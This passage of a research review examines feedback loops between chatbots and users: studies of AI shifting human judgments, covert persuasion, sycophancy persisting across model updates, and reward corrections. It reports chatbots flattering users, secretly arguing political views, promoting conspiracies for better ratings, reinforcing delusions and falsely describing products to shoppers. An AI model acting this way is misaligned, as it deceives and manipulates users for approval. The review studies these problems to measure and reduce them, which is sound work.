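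The measure also tracks the topics people write about, which aren't the same as their beliefs or the answers they prefer. A user who asks about immigration every day sends messages that vary little in topic, but she may have changed her mind about it several times.

### Can AI change people's judgments?

Experiments can test this first link directly. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these judgments chose "sad" for 65% of new sets.

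The classifier amplified the bias because the human judgments were noisy. When the researchers replaced those judgments with random labels, 53% of which were "sad", the classifier answered "sad" every time, which is the best guess when nothing else in the data predicts the label. When the labels were accurate apart from the same small bias, the classifier's bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

Fifty new people then judged sets of faces, saw the biased classifier's answer to each, and could change their own. Their initial judgments, made before they saw the classifier's answer, were "sad" about half the time at the start and 61% of the time by the last of six blocks of trials. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no such change. They also switched to a conflicting answer only 11% of the time, compared with 33% for people who saw the classifier's answers.

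AI can improve judgment in the same way. In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their own bias by only two points, though they underestimated its influence. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal* likewise reports that suggestions challenging gender stereotypes reversed people's stereotyped choices, while suggestions reinforcing the stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped.

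These experiments demonstrate only part of a loop, because Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the classifier on responses from the people it had influenced. They also did not establish whether the bias lasts. People may defer to an AI more readily when judging faces they saw for half a second than when answering a political question.

AI can also shift people's opinions, at least when it helps them write about a topic. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. According to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), participants whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

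A later study by some of the same researchers tested biased autocomplete suggestions on several political and social issues. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that attitudes shifted even among people who didn't use the suggested text, and that warning people about the bias beforehand or afterward did not help.

But agreement doesn't always make people more certain. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's political views through conversation. The conversations reduced people's confidence for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could increase it. In personal quarrels, by contrast, Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies made people more certain they were right. People may have more settled views about politics than about a recent quarrel, or they may care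 more about being told they behaved well than about having their political views affirmed.

### Eight weeks of everyday use

In most of these experiments, people had to pay attention to the subject on which the AI was biased. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and paid registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups.

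One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, and people in one of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a proposed payment of $1,500 a month. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller change runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so that change may be zero.

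One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. But this can't fully explain it, because the estimated effect on those who did receive the argument was only 0.068 standard deviations. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

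These results suggest that a chatbot's opinion on one political subject spreads slowly, even when someone intends it to spread. They are less informative about sycophancy or overconfidence, because the chatbot argued against its users, whereas training on approval can favour agreeing with them. Users might also get used to a flattering or confident tone much faster than they adopt a view about basic income, since they can encounter that tone in nearly every answer.

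Training on approval might also discourage open persuasion. Velez and colleagues used a reward model to score replies written under the covert and open instructions, with the same user messages for both. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher, even though the covert style changed fewer minds.

Chatbots can also win users' approval while changing what they believe. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Both kinds of chatbot changed people's beliefs, but people rated those arguing for the theory as more informative and collaborative. Training on these ratings would favour the chatbots that misled people. However, later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

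### Would changed users rate answers differently?

There is barely any direct evidence on whether chatbots change the preferences they are later trained on. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, lists as an open question how repeatedly labelling preference data shifts a person's own preferences. The question is about raters, but it also arises for users who chat every day.

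People's opinion of a chatbot as a whole seems to change with use. During the first four weeks of the study by Velez and colleagues, before the chatbot began arguing about basic income, users' average rating of their experience rose from 3.75 to 3.90 out of 5, and their trust rose from 3.27 to 3.42. The study had no comparison group that didn't use the chatbot, so other causes are possible. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Changes in how competent and useful the chatbot seemed, and in how close users felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it tailored its answers to the user.

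Greater satisfaction wouldn't by itself change what training rewards. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so a user who comes to like every answer more by the same amount still prefers the same ones. Chatbot use creates a feedback loop only if it changes which answers users prefer.

The closest evidence that chatbots change preferences is about whether people choose to talk to an AI or a human. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) had people discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, sometimes not the one they had asked for. Talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one later, even if they had originally asked for a human. In a separate 28-day study conducted with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI daily. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became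 personal. These studies show that using a chatbot can change a preference, but they don't show that it changes which of two answers someone prefers.

Chatbots could plausibly change the preferences they are later trained on, because people often have no settled preference before someone asks for one, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). When they removed the most inconsistent raters from preference data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing the rating interface or training the raters can alter the preferences people express, even when the underlying reward stays the same. But if preferences depend so much on the circumstances in which people are asked, earlier conversations with a chatbot may have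 little lasting influence on them.

Repeated exposure to a chatbot's habit could also make users like that habit less, as may have happened with the flattering GPT-4o update. In that case, users' changing tastes would counteract the feedback loop.

If tastes did move towards the model, even a small change could matter. Suppose weeks of use turned an even split between two answers into 51:49, a change of one percentage point. Under the exact solution of the RLHF objective with k = 10, training on those votes would multiply the odds of the preferred answer by (51/49)¹⁰, or about 1.5, and raise its share from 50% to 60%. The one-point shift in views about basic income may not have such an effect, since nobody knows how far a changed opinion carries over into ratings.

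A company could test this by randomly giving some users a frank chatbot and others a flattering one for several weeks, then asking everyone to choose between the same pairs of answers. If the second group chose flattery more often, the company could train a model on each group's choices and see whether the difference grew. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a browser extension could alter the answers people see, which would let outsiders run at least the first part.

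### Lessons from recommender systems

Researchers have studied such loops for longer in recommender systems, which suggest products, songs or videos and learn from what people choose. In these systems, a loop can affect the training data without changing anyone's tastes. A listener who plays a suggested song because it is the easiest option adds a play to the data, even if she would have liked another song just as much. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that a platform's recommendations can narrow when people increasingly follow AI suggestions and the platform retrains on the results. Rarely chosen items can disappear first. Something similar can happen with chatbots, because users can vote only for answers they have seen.

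Whether variety falls also depends on whether we measure it for each person or across the group. Suppose ten people each listen to a different artist, and a recommender then leads them all to listen to the same three. Each person now hears three artists instead of one, but the group hears three instead of ten. Researchers call this the diversity paradox.

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners using records from Amazon and Last.fm. The simulated users accepted recommendations with a fixed probability and otherwise chose for themselves, and the recommender periodically retrained on their choices. Users who followed recommendations more often could end up with more varied purchases or listening. Collective variety often fell, though this depended on the recommender and on whether it suggested products or music.

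Over time, however, each simulated user's choices became less varied in both datasets and with every recommender tested, even though the rate of following recommendations was held constant. That rate mainly affected how varied the choices were at the start, and had less effect on the later trend. Recommendations may therefore not be the main cause of the decline. Even when simulated users chose for themselves, they picked mostly from items that were already popular or that they had chosen before, which could narrow their choices without any recommendations.

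Evidence from real users is also divided. Barlacchi and colleagues cite studies in which recommendations narrowed what people consumed or increased polarisation, and others that found no short-term effect on political attitudes. Chatbots may behave differently, since a recommender tailors its suggestions to each person, while preference training usually fits one model to everybody. Convergence between users is therefore a more natural worry for chatbots than users splitting into separate bubbles, although memory and personalisation could produce both. Testing for either would require tracking individuals and the whole population over the same period, because a user who discovers new subjects through a chatbot may be discovering the same ones as everyone else.

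## Does a chatbot keep its answers when it is updated?

If training on users' feedback entrenches an answer, the answer should survive when the company replaces the model. This is hard to check because a chatbot can answer the same question differently even when it hasn't been updated. To find out what an update changed, researchers first need to know how much a single version's answers vary.

### Why the same question gets different answers

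The most familiar reason a chatbot's answers vary is random sampling, in which the software draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, makes the draw more or less random by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to total 100%. If two words have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of drawing the more likely word approaches 100%.

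Random sampling alone can make a chatbot's usual answer appear to have changed. If a chatbot recommends coffee 60% of the time and tea 40%, someone who asks twice has a 48% chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) of getting two different recommendations.

Answers vary even at a temperature of zero, when they never should. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, because each sum rounds down. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds up to 1,010.

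A chatbot's servers process users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The company found that exactly the same batch gives the same result every time, which counts against the popular explanation that answers vary because the processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order.

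To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used software in which batch size no longer affected the sums, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds on a task that took the standard software 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models.

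Queens is in New York City, so those texts differed only in wording. Rounding matters more for models that reason at length before answering. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small differences in a model's first few tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning and change its accuracy. Changing the number or type of processors can have the same effect as changing the batch size.

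A company can also change the chatbot by retraining the model or editing its system prompt. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025, just before it restored an older version of the model. The software around a model may also matter a great deal. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, some on ChatGPT's website and others through the API, the interface that programs use. Although OpenAI presents the API versions as a way to evaluate the website's models, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing delusions, through the API as on the website. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the harmful behaviour was greater on the website.

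### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports an early measurement of change between versions. It compares fixed versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023, at a temperature of 0.1.

One of their tests separated the effect of the update from random variation. They put 1,506 multiple-choice questions from opinion polls to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, and 27% of the answers differed. When they ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of the answers differed for March and 7.0% for June, so the update caused most of the change. GPT-4 instead began declining to give opinions on most of the questions, answering 97.6% of them in March and 22.1% in June.

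Other results attracted more attention. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the first version of the study, objected that the programming test had partly measured formatting. The June snapshot was worse at following the instruction to write only code, and the extra text it put around its programs stopped them from running. In a revised version of the study, Chen and colleagues removed this text and found that the share of working programs had risen from 52% to 70%.

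Another criticism in the reply was that the first version had tested only prime numbers. In the reply's test on 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June one nearly always answered "composite", so neither was much good at telling them apart. Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to their test and still found a large drop in accuracy.

The two findings are compatible. The reply used only composite numbers with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about 95% of composite numbers in that range have a factor below 30. The March snapshot may have spotted the small factors and guessed "prime" when it found none. The June snapshot skipped the step-by-step working requested in the question and answered "composite" almost every time.

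The reply's main point was that a model may still be able to do something it no longer does by default, so a change in behaviour isn't the same as a loss of capability. This distinction matters less for entrenchment, which concerns the answers people actually get.

### Correct answers that an update breaks

A model's average score can stay almost the same while many of its answers change. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points between the two snapshots, but 12.2% of its answers changed. So at most 8.2% of answers went from right to wrong, and at most 4.0% from wrong to right.

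Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, studied such losses in small open models that they had trained for particular tasks. They replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2 and tested both on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. Accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of all answers went from right to wrong, about one in seven of those that had been right. Because accuracy rose slightly, slightly more answers must have gone from wrong to right, so at least a fifth of all answers changed.

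Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found larger losses on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3, accuracy fell by 0.6 points, but 277 of the 951 answers that had been right (29.1%) became wrong. Even when Gemma 2 replaced its predecessor and accuracy rose by 14.2 points, 24.7% of the right answers became wrong. The models had to answer without any reasoning, and Llama 3 got only about a third of the questions right, so it had probably guessed some of its right answers.

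Losses were much rarer where the old model was reliable. Qwen3 got wrong only 2.6% of the school maths problems that Qwen2.5 had solved. On the multiple-choice tests, the answers that flipped were mostly ones the old model had given with low confidence. This pattern was weaker for maths and programming.

If a chatbot is more likely to keep confident answers when it is updated, preference training could make an answer last longer as well as appear more often, for example by raising its probability from 60% to 98%. But Sheng and Lu tracked only right answers, which two versions may share because both learned the same facts. Both versions would learn a popular wrong answer this way only if the error were also common in the training data.

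More recent models also gain some correct answers and lose others when they are updated. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested how well successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade the relevance of a passage to a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched human grades more often than version 3.1 did, but misgraded 5.7% of the passages that the older version had graded correctly. Some updates made the overall results worse. On one set of queries, with one prompt, GPT-5 mini matched human grades 35.6% of the time, compared with 55.8% for GPT-4o mini. With a different prompt, GPT-5 mini did better than GPT-4o mini.

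Yu and colleagues reran the tests on Gemini Flash models three times, found that overall accuracy hardly varied, and concluded that the changes between versions are real. This is convincing for the averages but less so for the 5.7%, because individual grades could still flip from run to run and cancel out in the total.

### How answers can change while a tendency stays the same

These studies measured whether individual answers were right. Sycophancy is a tendency across many answers, and it can persist even if most of those answers change. In the invented example below, a user states a mistaken belief in each of ten questions, and two versions of a chatbot either agree (A) or correct the mistake (C).

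| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | A | A | A | A | C | C | C | C | C | C | 4 agree |
| New version | C | C | C | A | A | A | A | C | C | C | 4 agree |
| Changed? | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | 6 changed |

Both versions agree with the user's mistake 40% of the time, though six of the ten answers changed. The first question alone would suggest that the update had eliminated the chatbot's sycophancy, while the fifth alone would suggest that the update had caused it.

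If the same share p of answers agrees with the user in each version, the share of answers that changed can be anything from zero to twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. Here p is 40%, so up to 80% of answers could have changed. Sycophancy can also rise while most answers stay the same. If only one answer in ten changes, but every change is towards agreement, sycophancy rises from 40% to 50%.

So an update can remove a particular error that users liked, such as the equal-time explanation of a wing's lift, and leave a chatbot just as likely to tell people what they want to hear. A test for this tendency needs many questions, and it should compare how often each version tells people what they want to hear, as well as individual answers.

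In tests on ChatGPT's website, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but still sycophantic. GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, weighted by severity. GPT-5 pushed back more, but its sycophancy score averaged nearly 1 per turn. Graders rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, so that score could mean mild flattery in almost every reply or strong flattery in about every third one. The comparison covers only 14 opening prompts per model, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, but it supports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 was less sycophantic.

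Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a test comparing a chatbot's answers before and after an update needs to be checked as a laboratory would check a new scale. Researchers first compare two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. They then change a model by known amounts to find the smallest change the test can detect. If the test later finds no change after an update, they can state how large a change it might have missed.

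Kaplan tested two small open models after training them on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The training changed only a few kinds of behaviour much, so a single score covering many kinds would have missed the shift. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on good advice, even when three-quarters of its training data was harmful, but with reasoning off it behaved worse as the harmful share rose. The study didn't test sycophancy, but if sycophancy works the same way, an update could appear to remove it but leave a tendency that resurfaces whenever someone turns reasoning off to save time or money.

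### What can carry a tendency into the next version

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o by May 2025. According to OpenAI, each involved new training on top of a pre-trained model, which would give the company a chance to drop behaviors that earlier versions had learned. But it often built an update by combining many small adjustments to its existing training process, so successive versions were probably trained in much the same way.

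Old preference data could carry a tendency into a new model. Suppose half of a company's comparisons date from a time when users preferred a chatty answer 60:40, and users in the newer half are evenly split. The combined split is 55:45. With a training pressure of k = 10, training multiplies the chatty answer's odds by (55/45)¹⁰, or about 7.4. A new model that would have given the chatty answer 50% of the time then gives it 88% of the time, even though users no longer prefer it. A reward model trained on the old comparisons would have a similar effect if the company kept using it.

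There is little direct evidence of how often companies reuse preference data or reward models when they update a chatbot. OpenAI doesn't mention whether it does so in its account of its updates. Companies have a reason to reuse older ratings, since keeping them improved results in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues. The goblin metaphors in the answers of OpenAI's models carried over between generations, but they didn't come from users' votes.

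A new model can also pick up an older model's answers by training on text the older model wrote. OpenAI says its supervised fine-tuning includes ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". If an older model's responses are slightly too flattering and nobody edits them, the new model learns to imitate the flattery before it is trained on any user votes. OpenAI hasn't published a test of whether this happens.

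*MUSCLE* provides experimental evidence that training a new model to imitate an old one can preserve old answers. To reduce the number of right answers lost in an update, Echterhoff and colleagues trained the new model further on the same task. Where it predicted the wrong next token, they pushed its probabilities towards the old model's, and elsewhere towards those of the ordinary updated model. With this training, the share of HellaSwag answers that changed from right to wrong when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1 fell from 10.27% to 6.10%, and accuracy rose. The method helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one.

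The researchers also wanted the new model to repeat the old one's mistakes where it couldn't correct them, because users may have learned to work around familiar errors. For the Llama models, the method reduced the number of wrong answers that differed from the old ones. This consistency is convenient for users, but it would also preserve a popular misconception. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that the new model might inherit the old one's biases, but they did not test for this.

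A company can favor the same style of answer each time it chooses which model to release. A new model may then resemble its predecessor without having learned anything from it, because the company rejected the candidates that didn't. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update partly because it did well in A/B tests, which is direct evidence of one such choice. Showing that the same preference decided several releases in a row would require the results for the rejected candidates, which OpenAI hasn't published.

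### The return of GPT-4o

Users can also preserve a chatbot's tendency by demanding the old model back. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it stopped letting people choose GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues cite news reports that users protested GPT-5's colder replies and that Sam Altman promised within about a day of the launch to bring GPT-4o back. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

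These users' attachment to the old model kept it in service, habits included, and they did not need to influence any training. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the old model was the more flattering of the two and the more likely to reinforce a delusion. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo and then a fake official denial to go with it.

Subscribers may have missed GPT-4o's warmth, or a style of writing that suited their work, without wanting the model to endorse their mistakes. But they could choose only between whole models, so supporting GPT-4o for its warmth also meant supporting its sycophancy.

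OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users' attachment to the model had delayed this by about six months, but the decision remained OpenAI's. In June 2026, developers could still use at least one snapshot of it, dated August 2024, through the API. Demand for a warmer chatbot could outlast the model, and OpenAI later offered a choice of personalities, including a "friendly" one, which gave users another way to get that warmth.

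### Keeping track of changes

Researchers and businesses can compare results more easily if they request a dated snapshot rather than a name such as "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI can point to a new model at any time. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for that name with an earlier benchmark's results from August, using the same 14 prompts. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. By October, helpful behaviour was more common by a similar factor. GPT-4o's API results were about the same both times, so differences in how the two teams ran the test probably don't explain the reversal.

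A model may change even when its name includes a fixed date. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o as an evaluator. In May 2026, a measure of the evaluator's influence on another system's preferences averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June, it was exactly zero in all eight runs. The researchers checked that they had used the same procedure and model name, and concluded that an unannounced update was the only plausible explanation. However, a fault in reading the model's replies could also produce zeros in every run, so this case is weak evidence that OpenAI changes its dated snapshots.

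Broader monitoring suggests that unannounced changes are common, including in services that run open models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 services from ten providers over more than four months. Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities behind it, so checking a service hourly costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. At one provider, Fireworks, the checks detected about 2.2 changes per service per year. The method can't show what changed, and new processors or software might shift the probabilities slightly without making the answers noticeably different.

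Companies don't always announce changes they know about. OpenAI didn't announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle, and has since promised to announce even subtle updates. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of how well public documentation tracks such changes, points out that a published safety evaluation may describe a model the company no longer offers.

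Businesses can protect themselves with regression tests, which rerun a fixed set of questions whenever the model changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block an update if it fails. If a business is worried about sycophancy, its tests should include questions in which the user states a mistaken belief. Each question should run several times so that random variation isn't mistaken for the effect of an update. The business should also log the model's name, the date, the temperature, the system prompt, the reasoning setting and whether the test used the website or the API. Without that record, the business may be unable to tell later why an answer changed.

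A business could also keep the old version for requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Accuracy changed by only −0.3, 0 and +1.8 percentage points in the three reported cases, because the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one had answered correctly. No single warning sign worked for every update.

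All these precautions depend on the old version still being available. In 2023, according to AI as Normal Technology, OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months. The GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024 lasted much longer, but a business that relies on a snapshot still has to switch models when OpenAI retires it. Anyone with a copy of an open model can keep running it, so Sheng and Lu could still test a Mistral model from 2023. Once a company retires a closed model, researchers can compare its saved answers with those of its successor, but they can't ask it anything new.

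## How can feedback be used without fixing the answers it favours?

A new model may be as likely as the old one to tell users what they want to hear if the company trains and selects it in the same way. To prevent this, the company can change how it collects ratings, correct the reward it derives from them, or refuse to release a model that agrees with users too readily. It can also reward something other than approval, or use each person's feedback only for that person. All these remedies have drawbacks, and most of the evidence for them comes from small models or simulated users.

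### Who rates the answers, and when

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts. If so, having other people rate the answers should reduce it, though how much would depend on how many of them share the user's false beliefs.

Suppose people who believe a myth choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses that answer 30% of the time. If the users who state the myth also rate the answers, the agreeing answer wins 80% of the time, which gives it a reward advantage of ln 4, or about 1.39. If the raters are a random group in which one person in five believes the myth, the agreeing answer wins only 40% of the time and has a reward disadvantage of about 0.41. But if 60% of the raters believe the myth, the agreeing answer still wins 60% of the time.

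Independent raters may also choose the more supportive answer even if they don't share the user's belief, and they know less about what the user needed. Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture by having users and independent raters rate the same answers.

Another option is to collect the rating later. At the end of a conversation, a user's rating depends on what they expect to happen next, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation. A shopper who is wrongly told that a television has the resolution they want is satisfied until it arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters the outcome before they give a rating. Real outcomes can be slow or harmful, so a language model simulates them. It can do this without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating, even if the simulation is inaccurate.

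In their main experiment, a small Llama model advised shoppers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see all the products' features, but the shoppers had to ask about them. A larger language model played the shoppers and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. When this model judged conversations as soon as they ended, training made the shoppers more satisfied but left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did. When the simulated shoppers learned whether their purchase met their needs before judging the conversation, training improved both their satisfaction and their results.

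The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of a chatbot trained in one of these two ways.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is 0 if a person buys nothing and −1 if they buy an unsuitable product. If they buy a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid. People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, so an A/B test based on those ratings would not have detected the harm.

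Later ratings help less when the outcome doesn't reveal the mistake. A shopper soon discovers that a television has the wrong resolution, but someone who believes the equal-time explanation of a wing's lift may never find out that it is wrong. The gain was also small on a separate test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better. The model scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on later ones. Liang and colleagues trained it only on shopping, so training on a wider range of conversations might do more.

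A company can also limit how much any one user's ratings count. If it accepted one vote per user on each subject, 250 hostile votes on a subject from one account would count as one. But an attacker with 250 accounts could get around the limit, and the company would lose information from people who rate many answers carefully. Hilel and colleagues did not test such a limit in their experiments, which used votes to insert false claims.

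In the earlier loan example, 100 people who loved flattery outvoted 900 who preferred frankness. A limit on votes per person would not help there either, because each voter voted only once. The company would instead have to divide each group's votes by the share of that group that voted. The 18 votes for the frank answer would become 18 / 0.02 = 900, and the 30 for the flattering one would become 30 / 0.30 = 100. This works only if the company knows both shares, which are hard to estimate from votes alone.

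### Correcting the reward

If the ratings favour agreement, a company can subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty that exactly cancels the rise in sycophancy:

penalty = ln( m₁ / m₀ ) / k

The penalty is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the average weight of agreeing answers (m₁) to that of correcting answers (m₀), divided by the training pressure k. It is zero if correcting answers already have the greater average weight. In the 60:40 example with k = 5, m₁ is 7.6 and m₀ is 1, so the penalty is ln(7.6)/5, or 0.41, equal to the whole reward gap. With this penalty, training leaves the chance of agreement at 50% instead of raising it to 88%.

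Of all the chatbots that are no more sycophantic than the base model, this penalty produces the one with the lowest KL divergence from the chatbot that ordinary RLHF would have produced. That divergence is the sum of two parts, one for changes in the split between agreeing and correcting answers and one for changes within each group. Because the penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, the odds between any two answers in the same group stay as ordinary training would have set them. The part for changes within groups is therefore zero, and the chatbot can still learn from the ratings which corrections are clearest. The other part is as small as it can be because the penalty lowers the share of agreeing answers only to the base model's level.

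The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy the base model already has, so if that model endorses a mistake 40% of the time, the trained chatbot does too. Calculating a separate penalty for every question would also be impractical. A single penalty is easier to use, but it prevents a rise only on average, so sycophancy could still increase on some questions.

The larger difficulty is recognising which answers to penalise. The company needs to know that the user's belief is false and to have a detector that can tell a neutral answer from a mild endorsement. If the detector makes systematic errors, training can teach the chatbot to endorse false beliefs in ways the detector misses.

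Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an answer. The probe is a simple classifier based on a weighted sum of these numbers. The researchers used about 400 examples and kept some for testing. A probe trained only on matters of opinion treated all agreement as sycophantic, so they added questions on which the user could be right or wrong. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward.

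To test the penalty, researchers asked a chatbot to comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. The chatbot wrote up to 32 comments on each poem, and they kept the one with the highest reward. When the reward came from UltraRM, a reward model trained partly on human preferences, choosing from more comments increased the influence of the user's opinion on the chosen comment, but adding the penalty reversed this effect. The test did not show whether the comments remained equally useful, or whether the penalty would work during reinforcement learning.

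A second reward model, Starling-RM, was trained only on preferences generated by a language model. Choosing the comments it scored highest reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and faster with the penalty. Reinforcement learning against Starling-RM made a chatbot only slightly more sycophantic.

One possible reason is that synthetic preferences are less influenced by people's liking for agreement. But Papadatos and Freedman point out that the language model that produced those preferences was itself sycophantic, and that Starling-RM may have been too small to learn the bias. UltraRM was almost twice as large, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic data. The chatbot trained against Starling-RM was also far from neutral. Its comments were more positive than usual for 70% of poems when the user liked the poem, and for only 7% when the user disliked it.

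Some biases are easier to remove than others. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, in *One Bias After Another*. To find the activations associated with hedging, for example, they subtracted the average activations for direct answers from the average for hedged ones. They then removed the resulting pattern from each model's activations before it calculated a score.

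This method reduced biases related to length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list. Average accuracy on the benchmark was 70.1% before the repairs and at least 69.3% after each one. Before the repair for hedging, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. After it, the models still tended to score direct answers higher on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong.

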